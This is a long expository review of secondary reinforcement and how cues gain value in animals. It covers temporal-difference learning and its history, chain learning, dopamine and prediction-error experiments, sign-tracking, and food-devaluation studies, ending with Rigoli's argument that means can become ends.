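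Temporal-difference learning can carry value back several steps in a single pass. Many programs do this with eligibility traces, short-lived records of the states they have just visited, much like the fading trace Hull proposed. When a reward arrives, the program updates all the recent states, changing the latest ones most. If the trace halves with each step, the rat's first meal gives the click 0.5, the tone 0.25 and the light 0.125. Without traces, the light would take three passes to reach 0.125.

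The theory also explains why this kind of learning can find the best course of action. In 1957 the mathematician Richard Bellman published *Dynamic Programming*, which set out a way to solve problems that involve a series of decisions. It relies on a condition that correct values must meet. In the notation of the chaining model, the condition is:

w\*(S) = Σ P(S, S′) × [u(S′) + w\*(S′)]

The star marks the correct value, P(S, S′) is the probability that state S leads to state S′, and Σ means adding up over every state that might come next. A state is worth the average of what may come next, counting both the immediate reward and the rewards expected after it. If a tone leads to a click worth 1 on 80% of occasions and to nothing otherwise, the tone is worth 0.8. A light that always leads to the tone is also worth 0.8.

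Dynamic programming uses this condition to calculate the best behaviour, and biologists use it to check how well animals do. The calculation requires all the probabilities in advance, but Enquist and colleagues show that the chaining rule gets close to the same values without them. Each time the animal passes through a state, that state's stored value moves a little towards the value of what came next. Common outcomes shift the stored value more often than rare ones, so over many passes it settles near the average in Bellman's condition.

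This works only if the learning rates are low enough for the animal to average over many experiences and if the animal keeps exploring. The animal must also be able to tell its states apart, which Cronin's pigeons apparently could not do.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested in the 1950s that secondary reinforcement might be useful in learning machines. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a program that learned to play checkers. It adjusted its score for a position towards the score it gave to positions a few moves later, so it could learn from a promising position before the game was over. Subramanian and colleagues call this the earliest known use of temporal-difference learning in artificial intelligence. In 1961 Minsky connected Samuel's program with secondary reinforcement.

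By then, psychologists were losing interest in secondary reinforcement. Enquist and colleagues note that it went out of fashion along with behaviourism, and that the influential mathematical theories of learning in the 1970s and 1980s left it out. Animal trainers kept using it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists who drew heavily on the study of animal learning, brought it back into theory in a series of papers starting in 1981. Sutton worked out the mathematics of temporal-difference learning in 1988, and he and Barto published their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, in 1998.

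### Why long chains are so hard to discover

In the worked example, the rat already performed every action correctly, and value took only three passes to reach the light. An untrained animal has to find the food before any cue in the chain has value to pass back.

Suppose the animal can choose among m actions at each step, only one is correct, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Its chance of getting l steps right by luck is (1/m)ˡ, so it needs about mˡ attempts to succeed once. With ten possible actions, four steps would take about 10,000 attempts and eight would take about 100 million. Any method of learning that starts from chance has this problem, and Enquist and colleagues say clearly that chaining does too.

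The problem is worse if an easier action also brings a reward. A young predator might be able to catch small prey with one action but large prey only with a sequence of several. Hunting small prey is soon rewarded, so the predator does it more often and has fewer chances to discover the longer sequence by chance. It may never learn to catch large prey, even if that would be worth far more.

If the animal tries only five actions at each of four steps, the expected number of attempts drops from 10,000 to 625. Natural selection has in effect removed most of the useless options for young squirrels, which cannot open nuts well but from the start mostly rotate, bite and pry them.

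Mild consequences for mistakes help even more. Suppose that after a mistake the animal can try again at the same step. With ten actions and four steps, it needs about ten tries at each step, or 40 in all, to reach the food. If one success is enough to learn a rewarded action, it now knows the last step. It has to find only three steps by trial and error on the second run, two on the third and one on the fourth. The total is 40 + 30 + 20 + 10, or about 100 tries.

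### Starting near the goal

An animal can also avoid the long search by starting close to the food. In backward training, the trainer starts the animal one step from the end until it has learned the last action, which the food reinforces directly. The cue for that action then becomes a reinforcer. Next, the trainer starts the animal two steps from the end, where the correct action produces this cue, and continues in the same way back to the beginning.

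The animal has to find only one new action at a time. If it has m possible actions, each step takes about m tries for each success it needs to learn a rewarded action. Learning time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the chain. If there are ten possible actions and one success is enough, a chain of four steps takes about 40 tries and a chain of eight takes about 80.

Experimenters routinely use this method. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats first learned to press a lever for cocaine or sugar solution. After five to seven sessions, the experimenters added a second lever, which the rats had to press to make the original lever appear. At first a press worked after about two seconds, but the experimenters gradually raised the average wait to two minutes. The original lever had probably gained value for the rats, since they would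 otherwise have had little reason to wait that long for it.

In forward training, the trainer gives food for the first action alone, then only for the first two in order, and so on. Training time should also grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, because the animal learns one action at a time. Enquist and colleagues compared this prediction with one study of macaques and two of pigeons, in which the animals had to press keys in a set order. The number of attempts rose roughly in a straight line with sequence length. This is weak evidence for chaining in particular, since any animal that learned one step after another would show the same pattern. Some pigeons also had difficulty with the longer sequences, and in one study only five of seven learned four steps.

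In forward training, the first action no longer brings food once the trainer adds a second, so it may start to fade before the animal finds out what to do next. Backward training avoids this problem because each new action leads into a sequence that the animal already knows and that still ends in food.

Animals in the wild sometimes get a similar advantage by luck. A squirrel may find a hazelnut with a cracked shell and learn to pry it open before it has learned to crack one. According to Enquist and colleagues, even occasional starts partway along the chain shorten learning dramatically. If the animal always starts at a random point in the chain, learning time grows with about the square of the chain's length. This is slower than backward training but far faster than when learning time grows as mˡ.

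In 1992, Aisner and Terkel tested the importance of the starting point with black rats, which in some places live on pine seeds. A rat has to hold a closed cone firmly, bend back a scale, tear it off with its teeth and eat the seeds underneath. Rats given closed cones had not learned to do this after three months. Some learned when given partly open cones with seeds showing. Only young rats raised by skilled mothers learned reliably, including those raised by skilled foster mothers, so they had not simply inherited the skill.

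While their mother fed, the young rats gathered around her and picked up loose seeds. Later they stole half-opened cones from her and worked on them elsewhere, so they practised the end of the chain first, as in backward training. They may also have learned by watching, and a half-opened cone shows a rat where the seeds are, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of passing value back. But rats given only closed cones failed completely, which would be hard to explain if they could easily work out the steps.

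Nut-cracking by wild chimpanzees is a harder case. At Bossou in Guinea, chimpanzees pick up a nut, place it on a flat stone, pick up another stone, strike the nut and eat the kernel. They start handling nuts and stones at around six months old but do not crack nuts well until they are between three and a half and five years old. Inoue-Nakamura and Matsuzawa watched beginners do about forty different things with nuts and stones, including kicking the stones and throwing the nuts on the ground. Five steps with forty options each give about 100 million possible sequences.

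Enquist and colleagues simulated this task with three features that make it easier. Young chimpanzees sometimes steal an opened nut from their mother, so the simulated learner went straight to an open nut 1% of the time. A mistake sent the learner back to the start only a quarter of the time and otherwise let it try again. A well-aimed strike opened the nut three times out of four. In the run they report, the simulated chimpanzee became proficient after about 1,500 attempts, or roughly four years at one attempt a day.

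The open nut was the first state to gain value, because of the stolen nuts. The values of the other states fell at first, because a nut is worth nothing to an animal that can't open it. They then rose in turn, starting with the states nearest the food. Success came quite suddenly, over about a hundred attempts. An observer might have thought the animal had just understood the task, although the values behind its actions had been growing for a long time.

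The simulation shows that a learner that neither plans nor imitates can learn to crack nuts. It is much weaker evidence that chimpanzees learn it this way. Enquist and colleagues chose plausible probabilities rather than measuring them, and the learning time depends on those probabilities and on the learning rate. They also left out the time a chimpanzee needs to become skilled at handling a heavy stone. Including it would make learning slower, though watching others might make it faster.

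The role of the mother is easier to test. If value has to pass back from the open nut, young chimpanzees that can often take opened nuts should learn sooner than those that can only watch. The same reasoning suggests why a skill like this can be common in one group and absent in another with the same nuts and stones, because the first chimpanzee in a group to crack nuts has to learn without taking opened nuts from others.

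## Dopamine and the brain circuits behind cue value

If the temporal-difference rule describes how animals learn, something in the brain should behave like its error term. The main candidate is dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release in short bursts in other brain regions.

### From the reward to the cue

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving small rewards such as drops of juice. In 1997 he and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing matched the temporal-difference error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, list the three findings that remain the core evidence. In trained animals, dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected rewards but less to expected ones. They also respond to cues that predict reward, and they fire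 less than usual when an expected reward does not arrive.

If the juice is worth 1 and delay doesn't reduce its value, the prediction error is 1 when an untrained monkey gets juice. After training, the error is 1 when the cue appears, 0 when the juice arrives, and −1 if the juice doesn't come. The dopamine burst therefore moves from the juice to the cue. This suggests how a cue could reinforce an action, since a burst at the cue might strengthen what the animal has just done, as a burst at the juice would.

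*Blocking* experiments test whether dopamine neurons respond to what an animal expects or to anything that has often accompanied reward. An animal learns that one cue predicts a reward, and the experimenter then adds a second cue before the same reward. The animal learns little about the second cue because the first already predicts the reward, much as in Egger and Miller's experiment. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons showed no dip in activity when the blocked cue later came without a reward, but fired when a reward followed it. The blocked cue had accompanied reward many times, so the neurons were evidently responding to what the animal expected rather than to that pairing.

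Dopamine responses to cues can reflect inferred reward as well as stored value. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* reports that rats' dopamine neurons respond even to cues that were never paired with reward, if the rats can infer that reward will follow. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, cues of this kind did not reinforce lever pressing, so a dopamine response to a cue is probably not enough to show that an animal will work to obtain that cue.

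### Stimulant drugs in the nucleus accumbens

Jane Taylor and Trevor Robbins changed dopamine levels directly in a 1984 experiment. Thirsty rats first learned that a light meant water. In a new-response test, they could then press two levers, one of which sometimes turned on the light. Before the test sessions, Taylor and Robbins injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into one of three brain regions.

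Larger doses of amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that receives a lot of dopamine, made the rats press the lever for the light more, but not the other lever. Injections into the caudate nucleus had a similar but much more variable effect, and injections into the thalamus had none. In a second experiment, the drug made rats work harder for a light and tone that had predicted water in training, but had no effect on rats that had received the cue and water at random. This suggests that amphetamine did not simply make rats like lights and tones.

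In 1986, Taylor and Robbins destroyed most of the dopamine supply to the nucleus accumbens in some rats, and amphetamine no longer increased their pressing for the cue. Amphetamine still increased pressing in rats with the same damage in the caudate nucleus. The rats with accumbens damage still preferred the lever that produced the cue when they received apomorphine, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors, so they had apparently not forgotten what the cue meant.

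The rats in both experiments had learned about the cue before they received any amphetamine. Dopamine can therefore affect how hard an animal works for a cue that is already reinforcing, apart from any role it has in making the cue reinforcing. Treating dopamine only as a teaching signal leaves out this more immediate effect.

The accumbens also receives input from the amygdala, where information about cues and rewards converges on the same neurons. According to Fernando and colleagues, the basolateral part of the amygdala probably stores what a particular cue predicts, while the central nucleus stores a more general link between the cue and something good or bad. They describe an experiment by Corbit and Balleine in which rats pressed one lever for food pellets and another for sugar. A sound that predicted sugar made normal rats press both levers more, especially the sugar lever. Damage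 to the basolateral part removed the extra effect on the sugar lever, while damage to the central nucleus removed the general increase.

The sound in that experiment came before the rats pressed, so it prompted the pressing rather than reinforcing it. But the experiment suggests that the basolateral amygdala could contribute to secondary reinforcement by supplying the accumbens with information about which reward a cue predicts.

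### Cues paired with dopamine alone

If dopamine makes cues reinforcing, it should be possible to create a secondary reinforcer without food or water. Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) did this with optogenetics in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*. They used a virus to give rats' dopamine neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could make the neurons fire.

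A light and tone came on for seven seconds, and a laser stimulated dopamine neurons for the last five. Each session had 25 such pairings. The laser targeted the ventral tegmental area in some rats and the neighbouring substantia nigra in others. Both groups began to move when the cue came on, before the laser started. Rats that received the cue and the laser at separate times did not move in response to the cue.

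The ventral tegmental rats approached the light. When they later got a lever that produced only the light and tone, they pressed it readily. The substantia nigra rats ran or turned in circles when the cue came on, but did not approach it or press the lever for it. Saunders and colleagues then stimulated neurons according to where their fibres went. Only the neurons that send dopamine to the central part of the accumbens, called the core, turned the cue into a reinforcer.

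But all these groups worked about equally hard to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. Under Hull's rule, a cue that regularly accompanies a reinforcing event should also become a reinforcer, but it did not in the substantia nigra rats. The chaining model has the same problem, because it adds an event's value to both the action and the cue that came before it. The brain seems to strengthen actions and make cues attractive in partly separate ways.

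Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, found that rats worked for ventral tegmental stimulation alone but worked far harder when cues accompanied it. The cues may have become reinforcers themselves, or they may have marked which response produced the stimulation, as a click can in dog training.

### Links between events without value

The opposite kind of experiment prevents the dopamine burst. In a 2020 experiment by Maes and colleagues, described in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, rats first learned that a cue predicted food. The experimenters then presented a new cue before the old one, without food. Normally, rats would start responding to the new cue as well, through second-order conditioning. When the experimenters used a laser to suppress dopamine neurons as the old cue began, the rats later responded less to the new one.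 Suppressing the neurons at another time did not have this effect.

Suppressing the dopamine burst at the old cue might have worked by making the rats temporarily stop expecting food. Maes and colleagues tested this with blocking, adding a second cue to the old one. If the rats had stopped expecting food at the old cue, the food would have surprised them and they should have learned about the second cue, but they did not. The burst therefore seems to act as an error signal that teaches the animal about earlier events, rather than as the expectation of food itself.

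However, Maes and colleagues measured visits to the food port, and a rat might go there because it has learned that one event leads to another, even if the new cue has not become valuable. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested these possibilities separately in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. Rats first learned that cue A led to sound X, with no food. The experimenters then added cue C to A. Rats would normally have learned little about C, because A already predicted X. In some rats, however, a laser activated dopamine neurons for one second as X began.

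Later, X alone was paired with food. The stimulated rats then went to the food port when they heard C, so they had learned that C led to X. But they would press a lever only to hear X, not to hear C. On the usual reading of the temporal-difference rule, the dopamine burst should have given C a stored value and made it a reinforcer.

The rats had received only eight of these bursts after C, so this was a weak test. A second experiment used twelve bursts with a simpler pair of cues, and a third used 280 in a task with food. The bursts did not make the earlier cue more reinforcing in either experiment. However, the third experiment had only six rats in each group, and both groups already pressed more for the critical cue, a light near the levers, than for the others, which may have hidden a small effect. Even so, the three experiments are good evidence that a dopamine burst can cause an animal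 to learn a link between events without making the first one reinforcing.

Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, based on experiments in which the cue came after the reward. They describe dopamine errors as a teaching signal for links between events.

The apparent conflict with Saunders and colleagues may come from the different procedures. Sharpe and colleagues stimulated for one second just as another event began, so the rats could connect that event with the earlier cue. Saunders and colleagues repeatedly stimulated for five seconds with no second event. They found that one second was enough to make rats move when the cue came on, but they ran the lever test on rats trained with five seconds. Testing whether rats would press for a cue paired with one-second bursts, with and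 without a second event, would show which difference matters.

### Looking forward or looking back

A more basic disagreement is over whether dopamine signals a prediction error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the cues that came before it. They report that all eight of their tests of dopamine release in mice favoured their model over the temporal-difference account.

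Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain how the animal could turn this backward-looking memory into a prediction:

P(cue → reward) = P(cue ← reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The term on the left is the chance that reward follows the cue. P(cue ← reward) is the chance that the cue came before a given reward, and the remaining fraction is how often rewards occur divided by how often cues occur. Suppose an animal meets a cue 100 times and gets ten rewards, all of them after the cue. P(cue ← reward) is then 1, so the predicted chance of reward after the cue is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. In this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what came before it.

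If the rewards stop, the animal's prediction that reward will follow the cue drops to zero. Its memory that the cue came before past rewards stays intact, because there are no new rewards to update it. That would explain why conditioned behaviour returns so quickly after extinction. To erase the memory, the animal has to get rewards without the cue.

The 2026 experiments tested this with mice that had learned that either of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar water, until the mice stopped licking to it. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with B trials that still brought sugar water. Later, both groups also heard B without sugar water. When the experimenters restored the original arrangement, the first group started licking to A again within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had to learn originally,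 and 40% of its mice never relearned.

Suppressing dopamine neurons during the sugar water that followed B prevented the loss, and these mice relearned A quickly. Another group had five days of A without sugar water, then several days of only B, still followed by sugar water. These mice relearned A slowly, even though they had stopped licking to A before the B trials began. Several prediction-error theories explain quick relearning by supposing that the animal treats extinction as a separate situation and keeps the old memory. They have trouble explaining the last group's slow relearning, because the old memory should already have been protected when the B trials began.

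Jeong and colleagues measured licking and did not test whether mice would work for the tones. If secondary reinforcers follow the same rule, a rat that heard an empty dispenser for an hour should still remember what the noise meant, while a rat that kept getting pellets without the noise should forget. Researchers could check this by testing afterwards whether each rat learns a new response that produces only the noise.

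Burke and colleagues found another problem for the standard temporal-difference account. When rewards came ten times further apart, their mice needed about a tenth as many pairings of tone and reward to learn. The dopamine response to the tone also took fewer pairings, appearing after about four with ten-minute gaps and about 36 with one-minute gaps. In both cases it appeared before the mice began licking to the tone. The retrospective model predicts this pattern. The temporal-difference rule could account for it if the learning rate depended on the time between rewards, but the standard rule does not require this.

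The best recent evidence for the temporal-difference account comes from an experiment in which Campbell and colleagues gave mice an odour and then stimulated dopamine fibres in part of the accumbens. Dopamine release gradually began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come, although both changes were only about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. A group of accumbens neurons with D1 dopamine receptors also became more active after the odour and stayed active while the mouse waited, roughly as expected if they stored the odour's value.

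Campbell and colleagues then stimulated these D1 neurons in untrained mice. Dopamine release rose when the D1 activity began and fell when it stopped, so it tracked changes in that activity, as a temporal-difference error should track changes in value. In a more natural task with water rewards, the researchers silenced the same part of the accumbens with a drug. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the cue that predicted water and much more to the water itself, as if it were unexpected.

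The researchers also used the dopamine responses to estimate how steeply the circuit discounts later rewards. Their discount factor of 0.53 per second would make a reward five seconds away worth only about 4% as much as an immediate one. Another laboratory's estimate of about 0.9 would make it worth 59% as much. If the lower figure is right, this circuit alone could hardly explain why animals work for cues that come a minute before food.

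As of late 2026, the dispute is unresolved. Campbell and colleagues show that the circuit can compute something very like a temporal-difference error, but their evidence comes mostly from artificial stimulation. The retrospective account better explains how spacing affects learning and how memories disappear, but it has yet to explain why dopamine would follow changes in D1 activity. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* still treats the retrospective account as one of several rival models. Animals may well learn both forwards from cues and backwards from rewards, since a brain that computes errors could also keep a record of what came before its rewards.

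### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Animals with the same training also differ in how attractive they find a cue. In the usual test, a lever slides into a rat's box for eight seconds before food arrives, and the food comes whether or not the rat touches the lever. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and press or play with it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the food cup. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, since both change their behaviour when it appears.

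Many researchers explain this difference with "incentive salience", a motivational pull that a cue can have in addition to predicting reward. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs of it: the cue attracts the animal, the animal will work for the cue alone, and the cue increases the animal's motivation to get the reward. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, the ventral tegmental rats showed the first two signs even though they had never received food with the cue.

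King, Tripi and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of whether the first two signs go together, in *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*. They trained 1,528 rats with a lever and food for five sessions, and sorted them into sign-trackers, goal-trackers and an intermediate group. The rats could then poke their noses into two holes, one of which made the lever appear for three seconds without food. All three groups poked more into the hole that produced the lever, and sign-trackers preferred it most strongly.

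Goal-trackers therefore also found the lever reinforcing, but less so. The experiment did not include rats that received the lever and food unpaired, so some of the poking may reflect curiosity about a moving lever. Curiosity alone would not easily explain why the groups differed.

A rat's approach to the lever in training was most closely related to how often it pressed the lever each time it appeared in the test, explaining 38% of the variation in pressing among males and 48% among females. This close relationship is expected because pressing a lever that has just appeared is itself sign-tracking. King and colleagues regard these presses as the most direct measure of the lever's value, but the nose-pokes are a better measure of reinforcement because they produced the lever. The nose-pokes were much less closely related to sign-tracking.

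A cue's form also affects how strongly it reinforces actions. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) trained rats with a lever and a tone together, then tested whether the rats would nose-poke for each one separately. The rats worked harder for the lever than for the tone. Sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers for the lever, but the groups did not differ for the tone.

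A rat can approach and grab a lever but not a tone, so the lever may be more reinforcing for sign-trackers partly because it gives them something to do. This makes it risky to describe sign-trackers as animals that value cues more in general. It also means that a lever and a tone can differ as reinforcers even when they have been paired with food in the same way. A theory that bases each cue's value only on the reward it predicts wouldn't account for this difference.

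Living conditions can change these tendencies. Ishiwari, King and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation*, compared 200 male rats housed in pairs in standard cages with 64 housed in groups of sixteen in large cages with toys and running wheels. The rats from the large cages sign-tracked more and worked harder for the food-paired lever, but they worked less for a light that had never been paired with food. A greater appetite for stimulation therefore does not fully explain their greater interest in the lever.

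## Is the cue wanted for itself or for the reward it predicts?

A sign-tracking rat that pokes its nose into a hole to make a lever appear may want the lever itself, or it may want the food that usually follows. Devaluing the food can test this, because a rat that wants the lever only to get food should lose interest in the lever once it no longer wants the food.

The same test would apply to people. Rigoli imagines parents who give their children cake for passing exams, until the children come to value passing for its own sake. If that has happened, a child who stops liking cake should still want to pass.

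### Spoiling the food

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran the test with rats in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. The rats first saw a cue that came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just consumed. When the rats later got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar, they still pressed it.

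The rats first encountered the lever after the sugar had become unpleasant, so they had no existing habit of pressing it for sugar. If they had been pressing to get sugar, they should have stopped.

In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) found the same with flavoured pellets. For two to three weeks, their rats got three pellets with each thirty-second cue. The experimenters then let half the rats eat the pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and injected the rats with lithium chloride. After two or three such sessions, these rats refused the pellets. The other rats had the same injections but ate the pellets on different days, and they still liked them.

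The experimenters then removed the food cup and tested the rats with a lever and a chain. One turned on the food cue for a second, and the other turned on a control cue, which for most rats had never come with food. The rats worked more for the food cue, with no detectable difference between those that still liked the pellets and those that didn't. But the preference for the food cue only just reached statistical significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a partial loss of interest in the cue.

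### A cue for one particular flavour

A rat can learn from a food cue both that something good is coming and what it will be. Burke and colleagues separated these two kinds of learning with a version of blocking, a procedure in which animals learn little about a cue that adds no new information.

Five rats learned, for example, that one visual cue meant banana pellets and another meant grape. They liked the flavours equally, although after filling up on one they preferred the other. The experimenters then played a different sound with each visual cue and gave banana pellets both times. The sound played with the banana cue was redundant because the rats already expected banana. The sound played with the grape cue came before a surprising flavour, but the pellets were no better than the rats expected. The rats should therefore have learned that this second sound meant banana, without it gaining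 any general value.

The rats worked for the banana sound about as hard as for a fully trained cue, and significantly harder than for the redundant sound. In a related experiment, Burke and colleagues made the food unattractive to normal rats, which then stopped working for this kind of cue altogether. Five rats is a very small group, but together the two experiments suggest that rats can work for a cue purely for the sake of the particular food it predicts.

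The loss of interest in the flavour cue also helps interpret Parkinson's result. It counts against the possibility that rats that become ill in their home cages don't remember, when they return to the test box, that the food has gone bad. If they didn't remember, they should have kept working for the flavour cue too.

Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, worked normally for a fully trained cue but not for the flavour cue. Rigoli concludes that the region matters when an animal wants a cue as a means to a reward, but not when it wants the cue for itself. Consistent with this, Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that rats with damage to the outer part of the region could not adjust their responses to a cue when the food it predicted lost value, but could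 still adjust actions that had earned food. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to help a cue bring to mind a particular reward and its current value.

Burke and colleagues also damaged the basolateral amygdala in twelve rats. These rats learned as well as normal rats to expect food after the cue, but they would not work for the cue, whether or not the experimenters had spoiled the food. So the basolateral amygdala may be needed for both kinds of learning about cues. However, the damage often spread into the neighbouring central nucleus, so it is unclear which of the two regions gives a cue its general value.

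The orbitofrontal result shows that rats can work for a cue without thinking of the particular food it predicts, but it doesn't show what they are working for instead.

### Cues paired only with other cues

A second-order cue, like Pavlov's black square, has never been paired with food. If animals respond to it only because it makes them think of the first cue and then of the food, their response should disappear when the first cue stops predicting food or when they no longer want the food.

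In 1972 Rizley and Rescorla tested this with fear. They paired one cue with electric shock and then paired a second cue with the first. They then presented the first cue repeatedly without shock until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second cue. In 1975 Holland and Rescorla did a similar experiment with food. When they made the food unattractive, rats responded less to the first cue but not to the second, as *Do rats learn conditional independence?* reports. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the second cue also kept its effect in rats when experimenters extinguished the first.

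The second cue in these experiments kept its value after the food was devalued. Rigoli takes this to mean that the cue's value had become fully independent of the food. The first cue's value was only partly independent, because rats responded less to it after devaluation in Holland and Rescorla's experiment but still worked for it in Parkinson's.

A simpler explanation is that the second cue had come to trigger the response. A rat that goes to the food tray whenever the first cue comes on might come to go there when it hears the second, without thinking of food or finding the sound attractive. Peter Holland found evidence against the simplest form of this idea. Rats tend to rear up at a light that signals food and to jerk their heads at a sound that signals food. When Holland paired a sound with a light that already signalled food, the rats jerked their heads at the sound. They had not just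 copied their response to the light, so the sound had more likely become linked to the emotional state that food produces.

A second-order cue can lose some of its effect when the first-order cue is extinguished. Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk (1977), in *Second-order conditioning of the pigeon's keypeck*, trained pigeons to peck a white key that came before grain, then showed them a blue key before the white one. The pigeons began to peck the blue key after about ten pairings. When the experimenters extinguished pecking at the white key, the pigeons pecked the blue one much less. These birds seem to have linked the blue key with the white key itself.

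The difference may come from how alike the cues were. Rashotte's cues were both coloured lights on a key, whereas Holland and Rescorla used a sound and a light. Gostolupce and colleagues note that the second cue also tends to depend on the first when the two come on together instead of one after the other. So Rigoli's "fully independent" does not hold for all second-order cues.

The few experiments with people give mixed results. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* (2021) describes one in which people learned that a chemical caused a disease and that the disease caused a substance to appear in the blood. Extinguishing the second link did not change how strongly they thought the chemical caused the substance. In a later experiment with a different task, extinguishing the first-order cue weakened responses to the second-order cue. In a third, some people got used to the loud noise used as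 the unpleasant event and then reacted less to the second-order cue.

None of these experiments tested whether an animal would *work* for a second-order cue after the food had lost its value. Rigoli acknowledges this gap. An animal might respond to a cue out of fear or habit, or because it expects food, and still not press a lever to get the cue.

### Why the order of training matters

The rats in *Preconditioned cues have no value* expected food when they heard sound A, a cue linked to food only by inference, but they would not work to hear it. These 22 rats had heard A before sound B twelve times, and then B before sugar pellets 48 times. Psychologists call this sensory preconditioning because the rats learn the link between the two sounds before either predicts food.

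The rats pressed no more for A than for a control sound with no link to food. But when the experimenters later played the sounds without levers present, the rats spent more time in the food tray during A than during the control sound, so they had evidently worked out that A meant food.

Fifteen other rats had the same training in the opposite order. They also went to the food tray when they heard A, but they worked for A about as much as for B.

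If a rat were planning, the order should not matter. In both experiments it could learn that A leads to B and that B leads to food, and so work out that A is a step towards food. The visits to the tray fit this account, since both groups made them, but the lever presses do not.

Stored values, by contrast, depend on the order of training. The chaining rule changes a cue's value only when the animal meets the cue, and moves it towards the value of whatever comes next. In sensory preconditioning, A is first followed by B, a sound that is still worth nothing, so A's value stays at zero. B later gains value from the food, but A's value doesn't change because A is absent.

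In the opposite order, B is worth 1 when the rat first hears A before it, so A rises to 0.5, while B falls to 0.5 because no food follows. On the second pairing, A stays at 0.5 because A and B have the same value. On the third, A drops to 0.375. With a learning rate of 0.1, A would rise for nine pairings, to about 0.39, before declining.

This matches another feature of second-order conditioning. Gostolupce and colleagues report that responses to the second-order cue weaken as unrewarded pairings accumulate. If the first cue is still followed by food on other trials, the second can come to signal that no food is coming, as Skinner had expected. In one rat experiment, this happened to some extent after only twenty pairings in which the two cues came on together.

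The same reasoning explains why Rizley and Rescorla found that extinguishing the first cue reduced fear of a preconditioned cue but not of a second-order cue. A rat has to think of the first cue to work out what a preconditioned cue means, so it fears the preconditioned cue less once the first cue becomes less frightening. A second-order cue has its own stored value, which doesn't change while the rat is learning about the first cue alone.

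Rats would not work for A, which is a problem for the idea that expecting food is enough to make a cue worth having. This is also hard to reconcile with the finding that rats worked for the banana sound because of the food it predicted, even though that sound was also supposed to have no general value. *Preconditioned cues have no value* suggests that the difference may be that the banana sound came with real pellets, whereas A had never come with anything that was valuable at the time. Perhaps a rat needs to have met a cue and a reward together before it will treat the cue as a route to the reward. The rats may also have expected food less confidently after A than after B, because they had to link A to food in two steps, and they may need a stronger expectation to learn a new action than to go to a food tray.

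### Rigoli's argument that means become ends

Rigoli uses these results to argue that animals acquire new ends. A light begins as a means, like the fridge, and Pavlovian conditioning gives it a stored value. Rigoli adds that this value enters the reward function, his name for the numbers that mark outcomes as good or bad in themselves. When the animal later considers what to do, it treats seeing the light as an end, a good outcome alongside eating. He relies most on Parkinson's experiment, in which the rats sought the cue when its usual consequence was no longer worth having.

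He thinks the same happens with bad outcomes. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue for electric shock, and people in a gambling task avoid options that come with a cue for punishment. Animals also prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. Nobody has yet shown that they want this signal for itself, since they also learn from it that they are safe.

Rigoli goes further and suggests how people might acquire abstract ends. Someone may win approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents, and come to value each of these. Their brain may then infer that all three show respect for tradition, and they may start to pursue that in new situations. Rigoli says this is speculation. Even if it is right, the person might still respect tradition because they expect approval, so showing that respect for tradition had become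 an end in itself would require a test like Parkinson's, with approval in place of sugar.

### A new desire or an out-of-date value?

Parkinson's result rules out the simplest view, that rats work for a cue only because they want the particular food that was paired with it. It is weaker evidence that rats want the cue for itself.

One reason is that illness put the rats off only the sugar. They still wanted other food, so a cue that means "something good to eat" might still have seemed worth pursuing. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi, Berman and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence for this. A sound that predicted one kind of food made rats press more for another kind. This effect disappeared when the rats had eaten their fill, whether of the food the sound predicted or of a third food. In an earlier experiment by Holland,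 putting rats off the predicted food did not remove the effect. A cue's general pull may therefore depend on hunger even when it doesn't depend on wanting a particular food.

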